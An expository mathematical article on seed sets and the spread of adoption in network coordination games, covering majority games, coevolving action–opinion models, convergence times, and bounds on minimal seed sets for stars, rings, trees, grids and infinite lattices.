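People sometimes keep up a practice they privately dislike. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (Aghbolagh, Ye and colleagues, 2022) models this by giving each person an action, −1 or +1, and an opinion anywhere between −1 and +1. Each person sees the actions of some people and hears the opinions of some, possibly different, people. A person's payoff is higher when their action matches the actions they see, their opinion is close to those they hear, and their action is in line with their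 own opinion.

The convergence proof uses a weaker kind of potential function, which rises whenever a player gains by switching actions, but not necessarily by the same amount. The proof requires two-way links in both networks, the same parameters for every player and restrictions on who revises when, but its result holds from any starting state.

Raineri, Ye and Zino (2025), in *Controlling a Social Network of Individuals with Coevolving Actions and Opinions*, add seeds to this model and replace the potential with monotonicity. Let $\bar x_i$ be the weighted average of the actions that person $i$ sees and $\bar y_i$ the weighted average of the opinions that $i$ hears. On revising, $i$ chooses +1 if

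$$2\beta_i(1-\lambda_i)\,\bar y_i + (1-\beta_i)\,\bar x_i$$

is positive and −1 if it is negative, and keeps its current action if it is zero. The new opinion is $(1-\lambda_i)\bar y_i$ plus $\lambda_i$ times the new action. A larger $\beta_i$ gives opinions more influence on the choice of action, and a larger $\lambda_i$ ties a person's opinion more closely to that person's own action.

When someone else's action or opinion rises, a person's updated action and opinion rise or stay the same. Suppose everyone starts at −1 and an outsider then holds some people's actions, opinions or both at +1. The first revisions cannot go down, because everyone else starts at the lowest value. At each later revision, a person sees and hears values no lower than last time, so their own action and opinion never fall. All actions therefore stop changing after a finite time, while opinions approach their final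 values gradually.

This proof allows one-way links and different parameters for different people. Any number of people may revise at once, as long as everybody gets a turn within some fixed number of steps. The proof doesn't apply to every start, because from a mixed start actions and opinions can both rise and fall. But a seed set that succeeds from the start at −1 also succeeds from every other start, because those runs always stay at or above the run that starts at −1.

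The sufficiency test carries over, except that each round must also compute opinions. A round fixes the current actions, solves a set of linear equations for the resulting opinions, and moves to +1 everyone who would then strictly prefer it. When no one else moves, the seeds have succeeded if everyone is on +1 and failed otherwise. The test takes time of order $n^3$. It is the counterpart of the strict test because a tied person stays at −1. When every $\lambda_i$ is 1, the model reduces to the majority game, and a1, a2 and b2 would then fail in the eight-player network.

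Controlling opinions as well as actions can reduce the number of seed players needed. In a large network where everyone is linked to everyone else, controlling actions alone takes more than half the people, as in the majority game. Controlling both takes only about 30% when $\lambda = 1/4$ and $\beta = 1/2$, according to a condition Raineri and colleagues derive. They also tried the model on a contact network of 84 people in a village in Malawi. Controlling both the actions and the opinions of 20 people was enough for consensus there, but controlling opinions alone was not.

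Recent work still uses potentials. *Modelling the coevolution of opinion dynamics and decision making in social dilemmas* (2026) first shows that actions settle, then uses a potential to show that opinions settle too. Its theorem again assumes symmetric links.

### How long consensus takes

In the majority game, there are never more strict improvements than links. But this limit doesn't include flat steps, which leave the potential unchanged, and the network can spend a very long time on them.

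In a ring of $n$ players with one seed and random choice at ties, each update picks one of the $r = n-1$ non-seeds at random. The adopters always form an unbroken stretch that contains the seed, because a player inside either the adopting or the non-adopting stretch matches both neighbours and has no reason to switch. Only the two ends of the adopting stretch move. Each end follows an unbiased random walk, advancing by one player with probability $1/(2r)$ per update and retreating by one with the same probability, except that it can't retreat past the seed. (The last non-adopter strictly prefers 1 and adopts with probability $1/r$, the sum of the two ends' chances of advancing.)

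An unbiased walk needs on the order of $n^2$ steps to cover a distance of $n$, and here a step happens only about once every $n$ updates. That suggests a total of order $n^3$. To confirm it, let $R$ and $L$ be the numbers of adopters to the right and left of the seed, and follow the quantity

$$Q = R(R+1) + L(L+1).$$

When the right end advances, $Q$ rises by $2(R+1)$, and when it retreats, $Q$ falls by $2R$. The average change due to the right end is thus $\frac{1}{2r}\left(2(R+1)-2R\right) = 1/r$ per update. This is also correct when $R=0$, where no retreat is possible. The left end contributes the same amount, so $Q$ grows by $2/r$ per update on average. It starts at 0. At consensus $R+L=r$, so $Q$ is then at least $r^2/2 + r$ and at most $r^2+r$. Dividing by the growth rate gives the expected number of updates $T$:

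$$\frac{r^3}{4}+\frac{r^2}{2} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[T] \;\le\; \frac{r^3+r^2}{2}.$$

For a ring of 100 players, this is between about 247,000 and 490,000 updates. If ties always went to 1, the average would be 4,950. If tied players kept their current action, nobody would adopt. During this wandering, the potential stays at $n-2$ and rises only at the last adoption.

Zehmakan finds the same scale when all players on a ring revise simultaneously and break ties at random. With no seeds, the ring takes on the order of $n^2$ rounds to settle. Each round contains $n$ updates, so the total is on the order of $n^3$ updates.

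Other networks are far slower. Zehmakan constructs one in which simultaneous play with random ties takes exponentially many rounds on average, and a small change turns it into an example with a single seed. The modified network has 81 players. The seed is linked to 40 middle players, each of whom is also linked to one further player $z$, and $z$ has another 39 neighbours who have no other links. The seed is sufficient because the middle players can adopt on ties. Then $z$ has 40 adopters among its 79 neighbours and adopts, and its other neighbours follow.

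With random ties, however, $z$ can adopt only when all 40 middle players are on 1 at the same time. Until $z$ adopts, each middle player chooses at random whenever it gets a turn, so the chance that all 40 are on 1 at any given update is at most $1/2^{40}$. Even after 500 billion updates, the chance that the network has reached consensus is below one half. If ties went to 1, the network would reach consensus in at most 6,400 updates on average.

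Seed sets that pass the strict test avoid these delays. The first player in a strict adoption order prefers 1 whatever the other non-seeds do, so it switches to 1 at its first turn and stays there. The next player is then in the same position, and so on down the order. With $r$ non-seeds, each waits $r$ updates on average for its turn, so consensus takes at most $r^2$ updates on average from any starting state and under any tie rule. In the eight-player network, adding b3 as a fourth seed leaves four non-seeds, so consensus takes at most 16 updates on average.

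## How many seeds are always enough?

Under weak majority, every network has a sufficient seed set containing at most half of its players, provided that each player has at least one neighbour, which we assume from here on. This result has two short proofs, which generally produce different seed sets.

### Half the players, by way of a game of disagreement

Durand and colleagues prove the bound with the *minority game* on the same network. In this game, a player's payoff is the number of neighbours whose action differs from its own. The game's potential is the majority potential with its sign reversed, so each strict improvement adds boundary links, and play settles if players move one at a time.

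The players start from any split between 1 and 0, and switch sides one at a time whenever they strictly gain in the minority game. When the moves stop, no player would gain by switching, so every player has at least half of its neighbours on the opposite side.

In the majority game, if either of the two sides is seeded, every player on the other side has at least half of its neighbours among the seeds and can adopt at once. Each side is therefore a sufficient seed set. The two sides have $n$ players in total, so one of them has at most $n/2$.

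Suppose that in the eight-player network, the a-group starts on 1 and the b-group on 0. Players a1, a2, b2 and b3 each gain by switching in turn, and the number of boundary links rises from 1 to 4, 5, 8 and then 9. This leaves a3, a4, b2 and b3 on 1, and these four players are a sufficient seed set.

But three seeds are enough in this network, and the minority game never produces a set of three. If three members of a group were on the same side, at least two of them would be non-bridge players with two of their three neighbours on their own side, so they would switch. Every equilibrium therefore splits each group two and two. The seeds a1, a2 and b2 work only because b1 adopts before b3 and b4, whereas a seed set from the minority game converts everyone at once.

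### The random-order bound

The other proof uses such chains. It puts all the players in a random order. A player with $d$ neighbours that needs $t$ of them to adopt first becomes a seed if fewer than $t$ of them come before it in the order.

These seeds are sufficient because the non-seeds adopt one after another, from the front of the order. When a non-seed's turn comes, every player ahead of it is a seed or has already adopted, and at least $t$ of those players are its neighbours, so it adopts.

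To count the seeds, look at one player together with its $d$ neighbours. The player is equally likely to come first, second, or in any other place among these $d+1$ people, and it becomes a seed if it is in one of the first $t$ places. That happens with probability $t/(d+1)$. The expected number of seeds is therefore

$$\sum_i \frac{t_i}{d_i+1},$$

where the sum runs over all players. At least one order does no worse than the average, so a sufficient seed set of at most this size exists.

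Under weak majority, a player with an odd number of neighbours adds exactly 1/2 to the sum, and a player with an even number $d$ adds $1/2 - 1/(2(d+1))$. The total is therefore at most $n/2$, which proves the half bound again. In the eight-player network, six players add 1/2 and the two bridge players add 2/5, for a total of 3.8. Since the number of seeds is a whole number, some order gives at most three seeds. One such order is a1, a2, a3, a4, b2, b1, b3, b4, whose seeds are a1, a2 and b2.

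The random-order bound is not always the better of the two:

| Network, weak majority | Smaller side in the minority game | Random-order sum | Smallest seed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight players in two groups | 4 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Ring of four | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Star with four outer players | 1 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Complete network of five | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the star, each outer player wants to differ from the centre, so the centre ends up alone on one side in the minority game. Each outer player still contributes 1/2 to the random-order sum.

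Ackerman, Ben-Zwi and Wolfovitz proved the random-order bound for arbitrary thresholds in *Combinatorial Model and Bounds for Target Set Selection* (2010). Reichman independently found it for the case where everyone needs the same number $k$ of adopters, first in *Influence is a Matter of Degree* (2010) and then in *New bounds for contagious sets* (2012). In a related earlier result, Alon, Kahn and Seymour proved in 1987 that large, sparsely linked sets exist. Random ordering also gives such sets. Each member of the chosen set has fewer than $k$ neighbours ahead of it, so the links within the set are sparse, and some order gives a set at least as large as the average.

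Both proofs choose the seeds deterministically. Ackerman and his co-authors build the order step by step, making each choice so that the expected number of seeds does not increase. Among the players who still have at least $k$ neighbours, Reichman repeatedly deletes the one with the fewest, until no such player remains. The remaining players become the seeds, and the deleted players adopt in reverse order of deletion.

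This meets the bound because deleting a player never increases the sum. Suppose the deleted player has $\delta$ neighbours. Its term $k/(\delta+1)$ leaves the sum. A neighbour with $D \ge \delta$ neighbours loses one, so its term rises from $k/(D+1)$ to $k/D$, an increase of at most $k/(\delta(\delta+1))$. (A neighbour with fewer than $k$ neighbours counts as 1 before and after.) There are at most $\delta$ such increases, so they total at most $k/(\delta+1)$, the term that was removed. At the end each remaining player counts as 1, so the sum equals the number of seeds.

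Reichman's paper also indicates how many seeds the chains save. Suppose everyone has at least $d$ neighbours and adopts once two of them have. The standard random construction of a seed set that converts everyone at once uses on the order of $n\ln d/d$ seeds, while choosing seeds using a random order requires at most $2n/(d+1)$.

### Where the sum is too generous

The random-order sum is too high for the star because it includes players with a single neighbour, who will follow that neighbour anyway. *Discovering Small Target Sets in Social Networks* (Cordasco, Gargano and colleagues, 2016) corrects this for connected networks of at least three players. Its bound leaves out every player who has one neighbour and needs one adopter, and it counts only the remaining neighbours of everyone else. Each player adds at most 1 to the sum. In the star with four outer players, only the centre remains,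 and the bound falls from 2.4 to the correct value of 1.

Lower thresholds should need fewer seeds, but the sum can stay large. Garbe, Mycroft and McDowell (2016), in *Contagious Sets in a Degree-Proportional Bootstrap Percolation Process*, give the example of a star whose outer players are also linked in pairs. If the threshold is low, each outer player needs only one adopting neighbour, so seeding the centre is enough. Yet the sum is about $n/3$ because each outer player has two neighbours.

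For a common threshold $\rho$, they prove that a connected network needs either one seed or fewer than $2\rho n$ seeds. Earlier bounds had a constant of 5.83 and then 4.92 instead of 2, and no constant smaller than 2 works for every $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, a complete network of 12 players needs two seeds, because one adopter among 11 neighbours is just under a tenth. The bound $2\rho n$ is 2.4 in this case. At $\rho = 1/2$ the theorem guarantees only that fewer than $n$ seeds are needed, so it is useful for low thresholds but not for the majority game.

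*Solving Target Set Selection with Bounded Thresholds Faster than $2^n$* (2018) covers a case between these, in which each player needs at most a third of their neighbours, rounded up. It uses a random ordering of the players to show that $0.45n$ seeds are enough in any connected network of at least three players. This is only a modest improvement on $n/2$ because rounding up means that a player with four neighbours still needs two of them.

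### A limit on every minimal set

All these results promise that some small seed set exists. Khoshkhah, Soltani and Zaker (2012), in *On dynamic monopolies of graphs*, limit the size of *every* minimal one. If $M$ is a minimal seed set, then

$$\sum_{i \in M} (d_i+1) \;\le\; \sum_{\text{all } i} t_i.$$

For the proof, call a non-seed secure if it has more seed neighbours than it needs to adopt. Now drop a seed $x$ that has $d$ neighbours and needs $t$ adopting neighbours. The secure players still adopt, since each has lost at most one seed neighbour. If $x$ had at least $t$ neighbours among the other seeds and the secure players, it would adopt too, and $M$ would not be minimal. So at least $d-t+1$ of its neighbours are non-seeds that are not secure.

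We count the links between the seeds and these insecure players in two ways. Summing over the seeds gives at least the sum of $d_i-t_i+1$ over $M$. Summing over the insecure players gives at most the sum of their $t_i$, because none of them has more seed neighbours than it needs. Combining these bounds and moving the seeds' $t_i$ to the other side gives the inequality.

If every player has $d$ neighbours and needs $t$ of them, then $|M| \le nt/(d+1)$, the same as the random-order bound. In such a network, pruning a sufficient set until no seed can be removed gives the same guarantee without drawing a random order.

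### Complete networks use up the whole half

No general bound below one half is possible under weak majority. In a complete network of $n$ players, everyone has $n-1$ neighbours and needs $(n-1)/2$ of them, rounded up, to adopt first. This equals $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$, which is $n/2$ rounded down. The smallest seed set has exactly this many players, because with fewer seeds no one else adopts, and with this many everyone does.

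A figure caption in the 2019 paper by Durand and colleagues gives the number of seeds that are always enough as $n/2$ rounded up, minus one. That formula is correct for odd $n$ but one too low for even $n$. With four players, it gives a single seed, so each other player would see one adopter among three neighbours, too few to make them adopt. The 2022 paper by Como and colleagues gives the correct number.

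Under strict majority, the smallest set in a complete network has $n/2$ players, rounded *up*. The two rules agree when $n$ is even, since each player then has an odd number of neighbours. They differ when $n$ is odd. For example, a triangle needs one seed under weak majority but two under strict majority, because a player with one adopting and one non-adopting neighbour adopts only under the weak rule.

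### How much strict majority costs

The triangle rules out a bound of $n/2$ for strict majority. A network of many separate triangles needs two seeds in each, or $2n/3$ in all. The random-order sum shows that $2n/3$ seeds are always enough. Under strict majority, a player with an even number $d$ of neighbours adds $1/2 + 1/(2(d+1))$ to the sum. This amount is largest at $d=2$, where it equals 2/3. Players with an odd number of neighbours still add 1/2.

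For connected networks, Chang and Lyuu (2009) prove in *On irreversible dynamic monopolies in general graphs* that $n/2$ seeds, rounded up, are always enough. They also start from an equilibrium of the minority game, which they describe as a way of cutting the network in two. Suppose one side is seeded and the other consists of several connected pieces. If some player in a piece has a strict majority of seeds among its neighbours, it adopts. Each of its neighbours in the piece then gains an adopting neighbour, which breaks any tie, and so the whole piece adopts. Only a piece made up entirely of tied players stays on 0. Chang and Lyuu adjust the cut until at most one such piece remains across both sides, and one extra seed makes it adopt.

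Complete networks need exactly this many seeds, and no connected network of the same size needs more. In the paper's voting-machine setting, connecting every machine to every other maximises the number of faulty machines needed to corrupt them all.

Khoshkhah and colleagues give a shorter proof of a slightly better result. They show that $n/2$ seeds are enough if the network is connected and at least one player has an odd number of neighbours. They look for an order of the players in which nobody has equally many neighbours ahead and behind. Seeding everyone with more neighbours behind then works, because the others have most of their neighbours ahead and adopt from front to back. Seeding everyone with more neighbours ahead also works, and the others adopt from back to front. The two seed sets share no players, so at least one of them has at most $n/2$.

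Such an order comes from building up the network piece by piece. Remove a player $x$, choosing one with an odd number of neighbours if there is one. By induction, order each connected piece that remains so that it has at most one balanced player, and make sure that this player is a neighbour of $x$. Then line up, from front to back:

1. the players from all pieces with more neighbours behind,
2. the balanced players,
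3. $x$ itself,
4. the players with more neighbours ahead.

The position of $x$ unbalances the players who were balanced and reinforces the imbalance of the others. Only $x$ itself may be balanced, and only if it has an even number of neighbours.

When everyone has an even number of neighbours, one balanced player may remain and must join whichever seed set is used, so the bound is again $n/2$ rounded up. In a triangle, the middle player in any order has one neighbour ahead and one behind, so a second seed is necessary.

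The corollary that states these bounds omits the condition that the network is connected, which the theorem behind it includes. Both parts of the corollary fail without this condition. Two separate triangles have six players and need four seeds. Adding a separate linked pair gives a network of eight players, two of whom have an odd number of neighbours, but this network needs five seeds.

The same paper shows that a connected network never needs more seeds than its *matching number* plus one, where the matching number is the largest number of links that have no player in common. This bound is much better for networks that depend on a few hubs. All links of a star share the centre, so its matching number is 1 and two seeds are enough however many outer players it has. A triangle also has matching number 1, and it does need two seeds.

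### One-way links

The minority-game proof uses a potential function, which requires two-way links. With one-way links, if three players in a circle each watch the next and want to differ from that player, no equilibrium exists, because there are only two actions and two of the three players must choose the same one.

The half bound still holds. The random-order proof works if $d$ counts only the people a player watches. Chang and Lyuu give a different argument, which starts with any division of the players into two sides and repairs it if it is bad. If seeding the second side fails to convert some player $v$ on the first, then fewer than half of the people $v$ watches are on the second side, so more than half are on the first.

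We now move $v$ to the second side. Seeding the second side converts more players than before, because that side now includes $v$. Seeding the first side converts just as many as before, because the rest of that side converts $v$ at once. The sum of the two totals has therefore increased. It can't exceed $2n$, so the repairs must end, and both sides are then sufficient.

For strict majority, Khoshkhah, Soltani and Zaker prove in *Dynamic monopolies in directed graphs* (2012) that $n/2$ seeds, rounded *down*, are enough if everyone watches at least one other player and no two players watch each other. The second condition cannot be dropped, because a complete two-way network with an odd number of players needs $(n+1)/2$ seeds, one more than this bound.

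The true limit may be lower still. The paper asks whether $2n/5$ seeds, rounded down, are always enough. At least one network of five players needs that many. In each pair, exactly one player watches the other, and everybody watches exactly two others. Under strict majority, a player adopts only after both people it watches have adopted, so the non-seeds must not contain a circle in which each watches the next. Any four of the five players contain such a circle, so two seeds are necessary.

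### Complete networks with unequal thresholds

In a complete network, every non-adopter sees the same number of adopters. Only their number matters, and this makes it possible to find the smallest seed set exactly even when the thresholds differ. Let $N(k)$ be the number of players whose threshold is at most $k/(n-1)$, that is, those who are willing to adopt once $k$ others have. The smallest number of seeds is

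$$s = \max_{0 \le k \le n-1} \bigl(k + 1 - N(k)\bigr),$$

and the $s$ players with the highest thresholds are a sufficient set. With thresholds between 0 and 1, the maximum is never negative, because $k = n-1$ gives $n - n = 0$.

**Fewer than $s$ seeds cannot work.** Suppose some set of $r$ seeds is sufficient, and choose any $k$ from 0 to $n-1$. If $k < r$, then $r \ge k+1 \ge k+1-N(k)$. Otherwise, follow the adoption order until $k+1$ players have adopted. Of these, $k+1-r$ are non-seeds, and each of them adopted when at most $k$ others had, so its threshold is at most $k/(n-1)$. Hence $N(k) \ge k+1-r$, which gives $r \ge k+1-N(k)$ again. This is true for every $k$, so $r \ge s$.

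**Seeding the $s$ most reluctant players works.** Suppose it did not, and adoption stopped at $k < n$ adopters. Everyone still on 0 has a threshold above $k/(n-1)$, and so do the seeds, since their thresholds are at least as high. The $N(k)$ players with lower thresholds must then all be among the $k-s$ non-seeds who adopted. So $N(k) \le k-s$, which gives $k+1-N(k) \ge s+1$ and contradicts the choice of $s$ as the maximum.

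Take eleven players with thresholds 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each has ten neighbours.

| $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N(k)$ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| $k+1-N(k)$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The maximum is 1, at $k=3$. Without a seed, the player with threshold 0 adopts and the two with threshold 0.1 follow. Adoption then stops at three, because the two players with threshold 0.4 each need at least four adopters. Seeding the player with threshold 0.9 adds the missing adopter. The first three join as before, the two with threshold 0.4 follow, and everyone else joins in order of threshold.

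Seeding the player with threshold 0 achieves nothing, since that player would have adopted anyway. In a complete network, a seed has the most effect when it is the player who would be hardest to persuade, so free samples do more good with reluctant customers than with keen ones. This depends on everyone being equally well connected. In this example, seeding any one of the eight players who would otherwise hold out is enough.

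Of Granovetter's two crowds, the one that riots in full needs no seed, because $N(k) = k+1$ for every $k$. The other produces a single rioter without a seed, but one seed is enough to bring in everybody.

Como and colleagues published a different formula for the smallest number of seeds in 2022. With $F(z)$ the share of players whose threshold is at most $z$, it reads

$$\Bigl\lceil\, n \cdot \sup_{0\le z\le 1}\,[z-F(z)]^+ \Bigr\rceil,$$

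where the plus sign replaces negative values by zero and the outer brackets mean rounding up. This can be one too high. For three players with threshold 1/2, $F(z)$ is 0 until $z$ reaches 1/2, so the largest gap is 1/2. Three times that is 1.5, which rounds up to 2. But one seed is enough, since each of the others then sees one adopter among two neighbours. For the eleven players above, the formula also gives 2 instead of 1.

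The formula goes wrong because it includes every share $z$ between 0 and 1. A player with two neighbours can only see a share of 0, 1/2 or 1, so a gap at $z = 0.49$ never holds anyone back. The error in the proof is to assume that a whole number smaller than $zn$ is at most $zn-1$. That is true only if $zn$ is a whole number. With $n=3$ and $z=0.4$, $zn$ is 1.2, and 1 is smaller than 1.2 but greater than 0.2.

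The formula is never too low and is at most one too high. For $z$ between $k/(n-1)$ and $(k+1)/(n-1)$, the product $nz$ is less than $k+2$, so the formula's gap exceeds the correct value, $k+1-N(k)$, by less than 1. It is still right to choose the players with the highest thresholds as seeds.

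## When can a few seeds not be enough?

One seed can bring a star network of any size to consensus, while a complete network needs about half of its players as seeds. To prove that a network needs many seeds, we have to show that every smaller set of seeds fails, and the simplest way to do that for all of them at once is to count links.

### Each adoption uses up links

When a player with $d$ neighbours, $k$ of them adopters, switches to 1 in the majority game, the potential increases by $2k-d$ and the number of boundary links (those between adopters and non-adopters) decreases by the same amount. Under strict majority, $k$ is more than half of $d$, so every adoption removes at least one boundary link. A seed set can therefore convert at most as many players as it has links to non-seeds. For example, ten seeds with 100 neighbours each can convert at most 1,000 others, however large the network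 is.

If no player has more than $D$ neighbours, $s$ seeds start with at most $sD$ boundary links, and they have $n-s$ players to win over. Hence $sD \ge n-s$, or

$$s \ge \frac{n}{D+1}.$$

A star attains this bound, since its centre has $n-1$ neighbours and the bound is then 1.

When everyone has the same number of neighbours $d$, a second count does better. Let $t$ be the number of adopting neighbours that a player needs. In an adoption order, each non-seed has at least $t$ links to players who adopted before it. No link appears twice in this count, because only one of its two ends can be the later one. The network has $nd/2$ links in all, so $(n-s)t \le nd/2$, which gives

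$$s \ge n\left(1-\frac{d}{2t}\right).$$

Guggiola and Semerjian (2014), in *Minimal contagious sets in random regular graphs*, give the same bound. What it implies for the majority game depends on whether $d$ is even or odd:

| Rule | Adopters needed | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Strict majority, $d$ even | $d/2+1$ | $2n/(d+2)$ |
| Either majority, $d$ odd | $(d+1)/2$ | $n/(d+1)$ |
| Weak majority, $d$ even | $d/2$ | none |

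The last row has to be empty, because a ring needs only one seed under weak majority. Under strict majority, the bound for a ring is $n/2$, and *Opinion Dynamics* gives the exact value as $n/2$ rounded up.

The bound improves slightly if we treat the last adopter separately. All of its $d$ neighbours have already adopted, so it accounts for $d$ links instead of $t$. With three neighbours each, the bound becomes $(n+2)/4$, and with four neighbours and strict majority it becomes $(n+1)/3$. *On the Decycling Number of 4-regular Random Graphs* (Lichev and Mitsche, 2020) derives both figures another way. In these two cases, a seed set is sufficient exactly when every cycle contains a seed, so there must be fewer links among the non-seeds than there are non-seeds.

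These are only lower bounds. Lichev and Mitsche cite a family of networks, due to Bondy, Hopkins and Staton, in which everyone has three neighbours and the smallest seed set has $(3n+2)/8$ players, rounded up. That is about 50% more than the bound requires. The eight-player network needs three seeds under weak majority and four under strict majority. Counting links rules out one seed but not two under either rule, because the count doesn't take into account where the links are.

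### Groups that each need their own seed

Which players form a blocking group depends on where the links are. Every sufficient seed set must contain a member of each blocking group, so a network with 50 blocking groups that share no members needs at least 50 seeds.

A binary tree with ten levels, in which every player above the bottom level is linked to two players on the level below, has 1,023 players. There are 512 on the bottom level and 256 on the level above that. Each of the 256 forms a blocking group with its two neighbours on the bottom level, because two of its three neighbours are in the group and the bottom players have no neighbours outside it. These groups don't overlap, so the tree needs at least 256 seeds under either majority rule. Seeding the 256 players is also enough, because everyone on the next level up has two neighbours who have adopted, and adoption spreads from there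 to the top.

A binary tree needs more than a quarter of its players as seeds, however many levels it has. It is therefore an exception to the claim by Como and colleagues that the smallest seed set is a negligible share of the players in loosely connected networks such as trees and grids. The claim does hold for stars and, as we will see, for grids under weak majority.

*Minimum Contagious Sets in Trees with Degree-Proportional Thresholds* proves that the smallest seed set in a tree has exactly as many players as there are groups in the largest collection of non-overlapping connected blocking groups. Other networks may need more seeds than this. In a triangle under strict majority, any two players form a blocking group, and any two such pairs overlap, so the collection can contain only one group, but the triangle needs two seeds.

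The same work, from October 2026, finds the largest number of seeds that a tree with $n$ players can need. Under strict majority, this maximum is $n/2$, rounded down. Under weak majority, it is $(n-1)/3$, rounded down, once $n$ is at least 10. The difference comes from the size of the smallest blocking groups. Under strict majority, two linked players can block if each has at most one other neighbour. Under weak majority, each member needs more neighbours inside the group than outside, so a linked pair blocks only if neither has any other neighbour. In a tree with more than two players, every blocking group therefore has at least three members. For every number from 1 up to the maximum, some tree with $n$ players needs exactly that many seeds.

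### The square grid

In a square grid of $m^2$ players, each player is linked to those directly above, below, left and right. Under weak majority, an interior player needs adopters among two of its four neighbours, a player on the grid's edge needs two of three, and a corner player needs one of two.

Boundary links alone give no useful bound here, because an interior player who adopts at a tie leaves their number unchanged. Edge players have an odd number of neighbours, however, so each of them removes at least one boundary link when it adopts. To make use of this, let $P$ be the number of boundary links plus the number of adopters who are on an edge but not in a corner. An adoption then changes $P$ as follows:

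- An interior player changes it by at most $4-2\cdot 2=0$.
- An edge player changes the boundary links by at most $3-2\cdot 2=-1$ and adds 1 for itself, so $P$ does not rise.
- A corner player changes it by at most $2-2\cdot 1=0$.

So $P$ never rises. Each seed adds at most 4 to the starting value of $P$, since an interior seed has at most four boundary links, an edge seed has at most three and adds 1 for being an edge player, and a corner seed has at most two. At consensus there are no boundary links, but all the edge players have adopted, so $P$ ends at $4(m-2)$. Since $P$ can't end higher than it started, $s$ seeds can reach consensus only if $4s \ge 4(m-2)$, which requires at least $m-2$ seeds.

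Considering the last adoption raises the lower bound by one. All neighbours of the last adopter are already on 1, so $P$ falls by 4 if that player is in the interior and by 2 if it is on an edge or in a corner. $P$ must therefore have started at $4(m-2)+2$ or higher. This gives $s \ge m-\tfrac{3}{2}$, and since $s$ is a whole number, at least $m-1$ seeds are needed.

Seeding the $m-1$ players whose row and column numbers add up to $m$ is enough, with rows numbered from the top and columns from the left, both starting at 1. These players form the diagonal next to the main anti-diagonal, which runs from the top right corner to the bottom left. Each player on the next diagonal towards the top left corner has two seeds as neighbours and can adopt, and adoption continues diagonal by diagonal to that corner. On the other side of the seeds, each player on the main anti-diagonal also has two seeds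 as neighbours, except for the two corner players, who have one each and need only one. Once the whole anti-diagonal plays 1, the remaining diagonals follow one after another.

Here is the 3 by 3 grid with its two seeds. The numbers give the round in which each player can first adopt.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | seed | 1 |
| Row 2 | seed | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

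One seed is too few because $P$ would start at 4 or less, and it has to start at 6 or more. Como and colleagues give $m$ as the size of the smallest seed set for an $m$ by $m$ grid, which would be three here, but that is one too high.

In a well-known puzzle, every cell of an $m \times m$ grid, including the corners, needs two adopting neighbours before it adopts, and the fewest seeds that fill the grid is $m$. The usual proof tracks the perimeter of the adopted area. Each new cell removes at least two sides from the perimeter and adds at most two, so the perimeter never grows. Each seed contributes at most 4 to the perimeter and the full grid has perimeter $4m$, so at least $m$ seeds are necessary, and a main diagonal is enough. The majority game differs from the puzzle only at the four corners, where one adopting neighbour is enough, and this lowers the minimum to $m-1$.

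Changing the tie rule has a much larger effect. On a 100 by 100 grid, 99 seeds are enough under weak majority, but at least 3,268 are necessary under strict majority. Under the strict rule, interior players need three neighbors who adopted earlier, while edge and corner players need two. Without seeds, the players would need 29,604 links to earlier adopters in total, but the grid has only 19,800 links, and each can count for only one of the two players it connects. Each seed reduces the total needed by at most 3, so closing the gap takes at least 3,268 seeds.

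### No finite seed set spreads above one half

In an infinite network, no finite number of seeds is enough if each player has finitely many neighbours and everyone has the same threshold, above 1/2. A finite seed set has finitely many boundary links, which join players on 1 to players on 0. Each adopter has more than half of its neighbours on 1, so its adoption reduces the number of boundary links by at least one. The number of adoptions therefore can't exceed the initial number of boundary links, and infinitely many players stay on 0.

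When the threshold is below 1/2, whether a few seeds are enough depends on the network. Stephen Morris defines the *contagion threshold* of an infinite network as the highest threshold at which some finite group can spread action 1 to everybody. He lets the initial players revise their actions too, but proves that holding them on 1 would not change the contagion threshold. By the argument above, the contagion threshold is never more than 1/2.

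| Infinite network | Neighbours per player | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 |
| Square lattice, nearest neighbours | 4 | 1/4 |
| Square lattice with diagonal neighbours | 8 | 3/8 |
| Square lattice, up to two steps in each direction | 24 | 5/12 |
| Lattice in $k$ dimensions, nearest neighbours | $2k$ | $1/(2k)$ |
| Linked families of four | 4 | 1/4 |
| Hierarchy with $k$ subordinates each | $k+1$ | $1/(k+1)$ |

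In the 1997 version of Morris's paper, each player is linked to the three other members of its family and to one outsider. Only a quarter of a player's neighbors are therefore outside its family, so each family is a blocking group at any threshold above 1/4.

On the square lattice with nearest neighbours, if the threshold is 1/4 or less, a player adopts once one neighbour has, so a single seed leads everyone to adopt. Above 1/4, a player needs at least two adopting neighbours. If all the seeds lie on one side of a horizontal or vertical line across the lattice, every player on the other side has at least three of its four neighbours on its own side, so none of them ever adopts.

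So no finite seed set works for the majority game on the infinite square lattice. This fits the result for finite grids, where the smallest seed set grows with the side of the grid. But as the grid grows, the $m-1$ seeds shrink towards zero as a share of the players. A small share may also be enough when the starting players are chosen at random. Morris cites a result by Lee and Valentinyi which suggests that on the infinite lattice, any positive share of random starting players spreads the action at every threshold below 1/2, even if those players are free to switch back.

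Contagion can become easier as players gain more neighbours, although a reader might infer the opposite from the table. Adding diagonal neighbours on the square lattice raises the contagion threshold from 1/4 to 3/8, and the threshold approaches 1/2 as interaction reaches further.

### Slow growth and uniformity

Morris gives two conditions that together put the contagion threshold close to 1/2. The first is *slow neighbour growth*, which means that the number of players within $j$ steps of any starting group grows less than exponentially in $j$. This tends to be true when people's friends know one another. The second is *uniformity*, which means that one can number the players outwards from some finite group so that, far from the group, everyone has roughly the same share of lower-numbered neighbours. If these shares differ by at most $\delta$, the contagion threshold is at least $1/2-\delta$.

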